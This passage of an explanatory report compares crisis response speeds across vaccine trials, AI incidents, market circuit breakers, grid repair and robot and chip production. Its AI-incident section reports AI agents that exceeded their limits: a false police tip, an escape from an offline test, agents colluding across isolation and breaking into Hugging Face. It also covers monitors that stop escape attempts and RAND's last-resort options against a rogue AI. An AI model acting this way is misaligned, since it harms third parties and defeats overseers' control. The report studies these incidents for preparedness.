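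The trial uses *ring vaccination*, in which health workers offer a vaccine to people who have been in contact with a confirmed patient, as Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* explains. These contacts are at much higher risk than the average resident, so researchers need fewer participants to find out whether the vaccine works. But the teams have to find the contacts first, and *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists, reports that many cases arose outside the known chains of transmission.

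### Which steps AI has shortened

IPPS writes that AI is cutting development "from years to months", but its examples mostly involve designing and choosing candidates. Programs that predict protein structures have mapped surface proteins across the virus family that includes dengue and Zika, which helps scientists prepare vaccine designs before an outbreak. VaxSeer, a system from MIT, picked better influenza vaccine strains than WHO in nine of ten seasons. WHO has to choose strains more than half a year ahead because factories need that long to make the vaccine. Better forecasts partly compensate for this delay, but they don't make manufacturing faster.

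AI can also help to plan trials, check data and write the documents that regulators need. IPPS still describes AI's use in adaptive trials, whose design changes as results arrive, as a potential benefit. For COVID-19, even if AI had eliminated the two days of design and the 23 days of final analysis and review, authorisation would have come after 301 days instead of 326.

The larger gains would come from avoiding slow steps, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for research in general. US regulators announced in April 2025 that they would phase out required animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, in favour of methods like computer models and small lab-grown tissues. This could bring the first human dose forward. If scientists know what antibody level protects against a virus, they can also measure trial participants' blood instead of waiting for infections. They would still have to wait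 several weeks for the immune response to develop, and for a new virus nobody knows the protective level at first. AI might predict it from related viruses, but somebody would then have to decide whether to trust the prediction when vaccinating millions of healthy people.

More computing does not make a trial participant's immune system respond sooner. It also does not add filling lines or freezers, although AI can help managers use existing ones better.

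### Faster trials and the safety objection

Faster trials could prevent infections and deaths that occur while a medicine is being tested. At 470 confirmed cases a week and a death rate of 49 percent, the Bundibugyo outbreak adds about 6,700 confirmed cases and 3,300 deaths every 100 days. In an epidemic that doubles every ten days, infections grow about a thousandfold in the same period. Much of the waiting does not improve safety. Researchers can write the trial plan before an outbreak and prepare the next phase while the current one is running, and regulators can read results as they arrive.

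A more radical proposal is the *challenge trial*, in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers under supervision. This would remove the wait for natural infections, but it is very hard to justify for a virus that kills half of patients and has no proven treatment.

A short trial can miss harm that is rare or appears late. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700 (the upper 95 percent confidence limit). At that rate, a billion recipients would have about 150,000 severe reactions. The Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine caused a rare clotting disorder, which doctors recognised only in 2021, after millions of people had received it. The Oxford Bundibugyo vaccine uses the same technology, so doctors will have to watch for the disorder.

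However, a slower trial with the same 20,000 people would probably have missed the clotting disorder too. Trials need more participants to find rare reactions and more time to find late ones. Removing idle weeks between phases therefore has little effect on safety, but shortening the follow-up makes late reactions easier to miss, and a harmful vaccine could also make people refuse the next one. For COVID-19 vaccines, US regulators wanted at least two months of follow-up for half of the participants, which better planning could not have shortened.

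How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on who receives the vaccine. Suppose a contact of an Ebola patient has a 2 percent chance of infection. The contact's risk of dying from Ebola is then about 1 in 100, far above the 1 in 6,700 vaccine risk that the trial could not rule out. For someone in a country without cases, the possible risk from the vaccine is greater than the risk from Ebola. It therefore makes sense to vaccinate contacts and health workers first, follow them closely and then widen the group.

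### Measures that need no new product

Other measures can start long before a vaccine is ready. The times below are rough and begin once somebody has decided to act.

| Measure | Soonest effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating patients, tracing contacts | Hours to days | Tests, staff and beds |
| Keeping people apart | Days | Lost income and essential work |
| Masks | Days from stock, months from new factories | Size of the stock |
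| Cleaner indoor air | Minutes for an open window, weeks to months for filters | Number of devices |

Early detection makes all of these measures easier. If infections double every ten days, finding the outbreak 30 days sooner leaves an eighth as many patients to isolate. In the DRC, the first Bundibugyo infections may have occurred months before the declaration, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026). Scientists had known the virus for nearly two decades and tests for it existed, but gaps in the wider testing system delayed recognition, according to Nuzzo's *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (2026). Recognizing the outbreak sooner required the right tests in the right clinics rather than a new invention.

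Isolation works best when people become infectious only after they feel ill, as is generally true of Ebola. Uganda confirmed its first cases of the 2026 outbreak in May, acted quickly and had ended its part of the epidemic by early September, according to Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*. It did so without an approved vaccine. In the DRC, 264 of the 372 deaths that WHO reported in its October update occurred outside treatment centres, so many patients probably stayed with their families while they were most infectious.

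Masks and air cleaning help against infections that spread through the air, but do little against Ebola, which spreads mainly through body fluids. Raising a room's ventilation from one air change an hour to six cuts the average concentration of airborne virus to roughly a sixth, though people talking face to face benefit less. Stocks also matter, because a billion people using one disposable mask a day need 100 billion in 100 days, whereas a billion reusable respirators could last the whole period.

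The effects of different measures multiply. If masks and cleaner air each cut transmission by 30 percent and isolation cuts it by 40 percent, an R of 3.2 falls to 0.94 and the epidemic shrinks. These percentages are assumptions, and few countries could keep up all three measures for a year.

With a faster vaccine, these measures can be weaker and don't have to last as long. Suppose an outbreak starts with 1,000 infections, and a government wants to keep the number below 10 million until vaccination begins. If that takes 332 days, as it did with COVID-19, infections can double no faster than every 25 days. With a 5-day generation time, that requires an R of about 1.15, which means preventing 64 percent of transmission if the uncontrolled R is 3.2. If vaccination begins after 100 days, an R of 1.6 is low enough, which means preventing half of transmission. Without controls, infections would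 double every 3 days and pass 10 million after 40 days, before even a 100-day vaccine was ready.

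## How quickly people notice, decide and act

Isolating patients can slow an epidemic within hours, and disconnecting a network can stop a worm within minutes, once somebody decides to do it. But people first have to notice that something is wrong and understand what it is. Often they also have to agree on a response with others and send people to carry it out. In the AI incidents of 2026, most of the delay came before anyone knew a decision was needed.

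### How long AI incidents went unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates this notification to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The website's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police. The incident probably stayed hidden for so long partly because it did no damage that anyone could complain about.

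Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and says the known cases had minimal impact. The company briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It also halted live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026).

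A more serious case took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real company's system during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be offline. Anthropic did not discover this until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that an earlier AI-run search had covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did) but missed the relevant ones. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts with a simple filter, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. A person spending ten minutes on each of those would need about 770 working years. This second search found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

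The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was much larger. The evaluation organisation METR investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems working on tasks by themselves) that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

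| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
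| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
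| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same model family |

The alarm that led to the discovery came eight days after the break-in began, but by then OpenAI's staff had been seeing signs of trouble for almost two months without understanding how serious they were. In June, responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to a test, which may have made it look less urgent. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Even after identifying its own agents as the likely culprits, OpenAI took nine days to shut down the last known version of the model family on computers it controlled.

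When Hugging Face was attacked, an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the attack first, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Other AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an emergency.

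Understanding why the agents behaved as they did took longer. METR published its findings 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. Its three investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an AI incident could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

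### What reporting deadlines can speed up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. These deadlines would not have shortened most of the delays above, because they are counted from when the developer knows about the incident. Anthropic, for example, could have reported the January incident in August and still met a 72-hour deadline. OpenAI informed the public two days after the alarm of 19 July but 24 days after the alarm of 27 June.

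Many incidents also fall outside such rules. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only outside "structured testing", whereas the break-in happened during a test.

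A short reporting deadline is still useful when other companies face the same danger and can protect themselves once they hear of it. Three days may be too little time to explain an incident, so regulators would have to accept a first report with many gaps.

### Automatic brakes

Financial markets, like power grids, leave some decisions to automatic rules because people would react too slowly.

On 6 May 2010, at 14:32 New York time, an investment company began an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Traders were already nervous, and buyers became scarce as the price fell. In the 15 seconds before 14:45:28, the price fell 1.7 percent, and the exchange's software paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover from what became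 known as the *Flash Crash*.

US regulators concluded that the pause had eased the pressure to sell and given buyers time to return. The timing supports this, although one event can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause. The pause applied only to futures. Individual shares had no pause that applied across exchanges, and many kept falling after futures began to recover. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 percent away from those of moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares that applied on every US exchange at once.

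Silicon Valley Bank failed almost as suddenly, but a pause would not have saved it. On 8 March 2023 the bank, which served many technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. In 2008 customers withdrew $16.7 billion from the US bank Washington Mutual in about ten days, so money left Silicon Valley Bank roughly 25 times as fast.

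Closing the bank stopped the withdrawals but made the fear worse, since more than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Customers of other banks began to withdraw their money too. On Sunday evening, a little over two days after the closure, the US government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Treasury, the central bank and the deposit insurer had to agree on this, and the weekend gave them time they would not have had if the bank had closed on a Tuesday.

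In the Flash Crash, a pause of a few seconds was enough for buyers to find bargains because nothing had happened to the 500 companies themselves. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, however, and uninsured customers who waited risked being last in line to withdraw their money. Temporarily freezing withdrawals without guaranteeing deposits would have encouraged customers to withdraw sooner next time.

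People may also act sooner if they expect a safeguard to stop them from acting later. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges began pausing trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closing for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, the fourth day under the new rule, investors hurried to sell before trading was halted, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

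A brake also has to react to the right signal, as the failure of load shedding in the Iberian blackout showed, and stopping has to be safe. AI tests suit brakes well because stopping a test does little harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test or reach the internet unexpectedly. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI in June 2026, by contrast, the on-call staff had to decide whether to stop the test. False alarms are the main difficulty. The filter in Anthropic's large search flagged nearly one transcript in 50, and engineers would soon loosen or disable a brake that stopped that many tasks.

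### Emergency options against an AI out of control

No comparable brake exists for an AI system that has already copied itself around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts that one country could in principle use alone and at short notice. They are an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. RAND presents this analysis as preliminary, and nobody has tried any of the three on a global scale. The times in the table are rough estimates based on related events, not results from RAND.

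| Option | Time to take effect once ordered | What it would damage | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Under an hour | Power grids, electronics and satellites | Years if many large transformers fail |
| Global internet shutdown | Under an hour in some countries, days or more worldwide | Payments, deliveries, communications and repair work | Hours to weeks |
| Specialised AI tools | Minutes to days if ready, months if not | Healthy computers, if the tools make mistakes | Days to weeks |

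The electromagnetic pulse is the fastest option and the hardest to reverse. A single explosion affects only the area in its line of sight, which is a few percent of the Earth's surface at the heights usually discussed, so covering the whole world would take dozens of explosions. The effect is uncertain. A US nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962 put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites, but most of Hawaii's grid kept working. Modern electronics are more sensitive, but a shielded data centre might survive while hospitals and waterworks lost power. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launch for an attack on them.

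Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage but would be hard to complete. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off most of the country's connections in well under an hour, because a few providers controlled them, and restored them five days later. The global internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no central off switch. Disconnecting them would stop copies of an AI from communicating or spreading, but a copy in a data centre with electricity would keep running. A shutdown also makes repair harder. When Facebook accidentally disconnected itself in October 2021, the outage lasted about six hours, partly because engineers had lost their remote access and had to get into secured buildings.

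Specialised AI tools could be more selective if somebody had built and tested them in advance. To work quickly, they would need access to millions of computers belonging to other people, and a mistake could spread as the faulty CrowdStrike update did. The tools are meant to solve the problem of keeping AI under control, but their makers would also have to be sure they could control the tools themselves.

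One country could act alone, but all three options would harm other countries, which would want proof that the threat was real. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. One of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. A government that suspects a rival state prepares to deter or punish it, but against a rogue AI it may need that rival's help. About one game week into the exercise, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The designers chose that interval, so it is not a measurement, but it seems plausible given how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents.

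Countries can agree within days if they have settled most questions in advance. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the members of the International Energy Agency took five days to agree to release 60 million barrels of oil from emergency stocks. They had created those stocks, and rules for sharing the burden, decades earlier. Agreement takes far longer when countries start from nothing. WHO's member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted one in May 2025, almost three and a half years later.

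### Repair crews and mutual aid

Companies employ only enough repair crews for ordinary bad days because idle crews are expensive. In a disaster, they borrow workers from each other under *mutual aid* agreements. When Hurricane Irma cut power to more than 4.4 million Florida Power & Light customers in September 2017, the company assembled about 28,000 workers, many from other states and Canada, and restored power to nearly everyone within ten days. It had called in many of the workers before the storm arrived.

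Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico ten days after Irma reached Florida. The island's bankrupt power company waited about six weeks to ask mainland utilities for help through the usual mutual aid system, and the last customers got their power back after about 11 months. The late request explains only part of the delay, because Maria destroyed much more of the grid than Irma had in Florida, and crews and equipment had to come by sea or air.

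Mutual aid, like the pooling of spare transformers, works best when most members are unharmed. Suppose 50 utilities each have 500 line workers and can lend half of them. If a storm hits one utility, the other 49 can send it 12,250 workers, giving it more than 25 times its normal workforce. If 25 utilities are hit at once, the other 25 can lend 6,250 workers, or 250 for each damaged utility, which increases its workforce by only half. Repairs that would take a week in the first case could take several months in the second. A software fault or a widespread attack could hit this many utilities at once, since neither is confined to one region.

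AI can help managers decide where to send crews first, for example by comparing satellite images with maps of the grid. It can also translate instructions for crews from abroad and guide less experienced workers through a repair, so more people could do simple jobs. High-voltage work and repairs on damaged buildings would still need trained people, because a mistake can be fatal.

### How people behave in disasters

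The first people to help in a disaster are usually those already there. The disaster researcher Yoshiaki Kawata estimated that after the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, about 35,000 people were trapped and could not free themselves. Neighbours, relatives and other local people rescued about 27,000 of them, and the fire service, police and army rescued the rest. The professionals had further to travel and too many buildings to search.

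Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s and have found much more cooperation than panic. Survivors of fires, earthquakes and bombings usually help strangers, and many put themselves at risk to do so. Slow reaction is a more common problem than panic. In the World Trade Center in 2001, many survivors spent several minutes looking for information, phoning or collecting their belongings before they left.

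Officials who expect panic can make the response worse by withholding warnings or holding back volunteers, which leaves people less time to protect themselves. Three days (two by some accounts) after Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered police officers to switch from search and rescue to stopping looting. Some looting happened, but many of the worst reports of violence later proved false or exaggerated.

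People do not always cooperate in a disaster. During New York's 1977 blackout, which lasted about a day, looters and vandals damaged some 1,600 shops. The 2003 blackout affected far more people and was mostly peaceful. New York was in a severe economic crisis in 1977, so conditions before a disaster probably matter as much as the disaster itself. People can also cause harm without panicking, as when bank customers withdraw their money or companies over-order to protect themselves.

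Most of this research covers disasters that lasted hours or weeks and left other regions able to send help. It gives good reason to doubt that society would collapse on the first night, but much less evidence about how people would behave after months without reliable food or electricity across a whole country.

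## How fast factories, power and robots can be added today

Several of the slowest recoveries described so far had to wait for a factory to make transformers, chips or vaccines. Factories would also limit how quickly AI could take over physical work, because they would have to build every robot, even though a company can copy the robot's software in seconds.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI study, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs and that demand for them is almost unlimited. They use two methods to estimate how fast production could then grow. In the first, they extend current trends and compare them with past emergencies. In the second, they work out how long the factories take to build and which parts would run out first. Throughout, they assume that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers are in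 charge, and they leave out robots that help build more robots.

### Robot production in 2025

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

Humanoid robots are growing fastest in number, but their trend is the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Quadrupeds already have paying users in inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers charge over 90 percent less for them than the American company Boston Dynamics, with basic models at about $1,600. Robotic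 arms are an older product and their numbers grow slowly, although China's industrial expansion sped up growth again in the 2010s after a long plateau.

If every trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots by 2031. These appear to be totals for all robots built by then, since the doubling times in the table imply that only about 73 million drones and 108 million wheeled robots would be built in 2031 itself.

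### Production after a demand shock

The memory-chip shortage of 2026 began with a sudden rise in demand that manufacturers will need years to meet. In some wars, manufacturers increased output much faster. The table gives each product's yearly growth multiplier, so 2.8 means output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
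|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 | 16 months |

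Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock would multiply the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped production, for example, now grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. After a shock, it would grow by a factor of 3.2 to 5.1 a year, doubling every five to seven months (they round this to five to eight). For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they expect doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

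The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out rubber and drones, the highest and lowest cases in the table. They are excluded because the American rubber industry started from almost nothing and still needed four years to reach full size, while drone makers began in small workshops without ordinary factories. With all six cases, the range would be 1.2 to 4.7, which is too wide to be much use in a forecast. The upper figure for quadrupeds is doubtful, because growth of 5.1 times a year would exceed every wartime case in the table.

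A shock to robot demand could have a stronger effect on production than these wars did. Robots that can replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so investors would pay to remove each bottleneck. But a wartime government can order a car company to make military vehicles, and few governments would do that for a commercial product. Production also grew in all of these cases, so they are a better guide to what is possible than to what usually happens.

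### Building the factories

To open a plant, a company has to put up the building, install and test precision machines, develop the production process and train workers. The *construction lag* is the delay between committing resources to a plant and its first output. Until that lag has passed, output can't grow much faster than it was already growing.

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months at best if money were not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, while converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford spent 8 to 10 months converting a plant of about 280,000 square metres in Louisville, Kentucky, to make electric vehicles. Conversion would make the United States nearly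 as fast as China, but only while carmakers had plants they were willing to give up.

The construction lag delays growth without limiting its size. Ten factories take no longer to build than one if there are enough builders and machines for all ten, so it matters how many plants the world would need. Denain and Rivière base their estimate on RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid robot factory in Oregon. It has about 6,500 square metres of floor, makes between 150 and 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume it will make 6,000 a year, or nearly one robot per square metre, which is close to the rate at which car factories produce cars.

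At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres of factory floor. The study puts this at roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and estimates that 40,000 people could build them and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Most jobs would not need advanced skills, so workers could train during construction.

These figures look manageable for a large country, but they depend on RoboFab raising its output at least twelvefold. The staffing estimate is even weaker, because RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square metre, making 10 million robots a year would take about 785,000 workers, more than six times the top of the study's range. Larger plants usually need fewer workers per product, but it is hard to know how many fewer until someone builds one.

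### Precision reducers

Electric motors work best when they spin fast, but a robot's knee has to turn slowly and lift a heavy leg. A *reducer* is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for turning force. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute with 100 times the turning force, minus some loss to friction. The gears have to fit to within micrometres, or the joint will wobble.

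A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The design in the study uses six planetary reducers, mainly for joints that carry weight, four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, and about a dozen strain wave reducers, which are small enough for wrists. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. If all of them went into humanoids, either type would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the 2025 output, which humanoid production would reach in two and a half years if it doubled every six months.

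Denain and Rivière made the same calculation for other parts. The right-hand column shows how much supply would have to grow to build 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year from current supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors and encoders, which measure a joint's force and angle | 1.25 million | 8 times |
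| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2 times |

More reducers alone would therefore raise production only a little, because sensors and screws would soon become the bottleneck. Public data on sensors and screws are poor, and the study's estimates for them are probably too low. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring do not limit production. A million humanoids a year, for example, would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras now made.

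The ceiling of 500,000 assumes that robot makers get every reducer in the world, although other industries need them too. The ceiling could also fall if robots get better hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require such hands, and better software has let robots with simple grippers do precise tasks.

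Reducer production is easier to expand than chip production because it needs no clean rooms. Manufacturers' existing plans would roughly double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock. Over three years, this would mean multiplying output by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, about as fast as US fighter production grew in the Second World War. Many Chinese reducer makers are close to the companies that assemble robots, so they can test and change designs quickly.

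### Three years after a shock

The study combines the two methods to estimate the annual production rate at the end of 2030, following a hypothetical demand shock at the end of 2027.

| Type | Past shocks applied to trends | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
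| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The first column is a simple extrapolation, and its range for drones also covers wheeled robots. For humanoids, it starts from production of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, by which time growth has slowed to 2.5 times a year in the study's forecast. The shock raises growth to between 3.5 and 5.5 times a year, and after three years at that pace production reaches roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

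The other columns are lower mainly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. If robot output grew at its old pace that year, it would reach about 500,000, which is also the most that the current supply of reducers allows. Two years of faster growth would then bring it to between 6 and 15 million. A shortage of reducers could widen the gap between the two methods. The drop is smaller for drones because their makers can expand without large purpose-built plants, and because propellers, probably the first part to run short, are fairly easy to make.

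Humanoids and quadrupeds would compete for the same parts, so they could hardly both reach the top of their plausible ranges. Ten million humanoids would need 60 million planetary reducers, and 15 million quadrupeds, with four each, would need another 60 million. The total is 40 times current output, more than the 10- to 30-fold increase that the study allows.

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is much more optimistic in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). He thinks that once robots can replace human manual labour, production could reach a billion robots a year within five years, mostly by converting car factories. He starts from 10,000 humanoids a year at about $100,000 each and assumes that costs fall by a fifth with every doubling of production. Ten doublings would bring production to about 10 million robots a year at roughly $11,000 each, making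 them far cheaper than human workers in rich countries.

The price argument is plausible, but the timetable would require output to double every 3.6 months for five years, faster than anything in the wartime table. Todd defends the timetable by comparing the weight of the robots with that of cars. If each robot weighs 70 kilograms, a billion would weigh 70 million tonnes, about half as much as the cars the world makes in a year, so metal would not be the bottleneck. But with the Epoch AI design, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Carmakers' experience of making gears in huge numbers would help, though most of their gears are larger and less precise.

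### Chip factories and their tools

Robots and data centres both need chips, and chip factories take longer to build than car or robot factories. Chipmakers work to tolerances of nanometres, a thousand times finer than the micrometres required for the gear reducers in robot joints. Builders must first provide clean rooms, very pure water and a steady power supply. Engineers then install the tools and adjust hundreds of production steps until enough of the chips on each wafer work.

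TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took 32 months, from April 2022 to December 2024, with builders working around the clock. The Kumamoto factory makes older types of chip, so it is a favourable case for speed.

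New chip factories also have to wait for equipment. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It sold 44 in 2024, and chipmakers usually order them a year or more ahead. If a large factory needs 15, a year's sales at that rate would equip about three factories. ASML can expand, but only if its specialised suppliers, such as the maker of the mirrors, expand too.

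In 2026, memory was in the shortest supply. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, had developed within six months and would probably last at least until the end of 2027. A factory begun in late 2025, when memory became scarce, would reach volume production in mid-2028 if its builders were as fast as those in Kumamoto. Any extra supply before then has to come from plants that were already under construction or from existing lines that manufacturers switch to the scarcer type of memory.

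### Power for data centres

AI data centres are a well-funded demand shock happening now. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75 percent more in 2026. Its satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, doubling about every 11 months. That is close to the fastest pace Denain and Rivière expect for drones or robotic arms after a shock.

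The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to grow more slowly than it did in 2025, when it rose 50 percent. Five more years at that rate would multiply their consumption by 7.6, but the agency projects that it will triple by 2030 and says bottlenecks have made faster near-term growth less likely. For all data centres, it projected an increase from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The agency's November outlook raised the 2030 figure to roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

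A few very large sites could account for most of that growth. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the November outlook includes 93 large "AI factories" with a combined planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts (GW), comparable to the demand of Great Britain. Running at full power all year, they would use about 440 TWh, or 85 percent of the projected increase. They would draw an average of more than 500 megawatts each, as much as a mid-sized power station produces.

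Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. Planning offices and grid companies have to study each request, and the large number of applications is delaying approvals, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than today's peak demand, according to the IEA's November outlook as reported by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). The IEA does not expect all planned projects to go ahead.

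Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues, including solar and wind farms, batteries and data centres. This probably overstates real demand, because developers can apply in several places and build in one. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term. For example, a data centre could get a connection sooner if it agreed to draw less power in the busiest hours. AI could help grid companies study applications and find spare capacity, though regulators would still have to change the rules.

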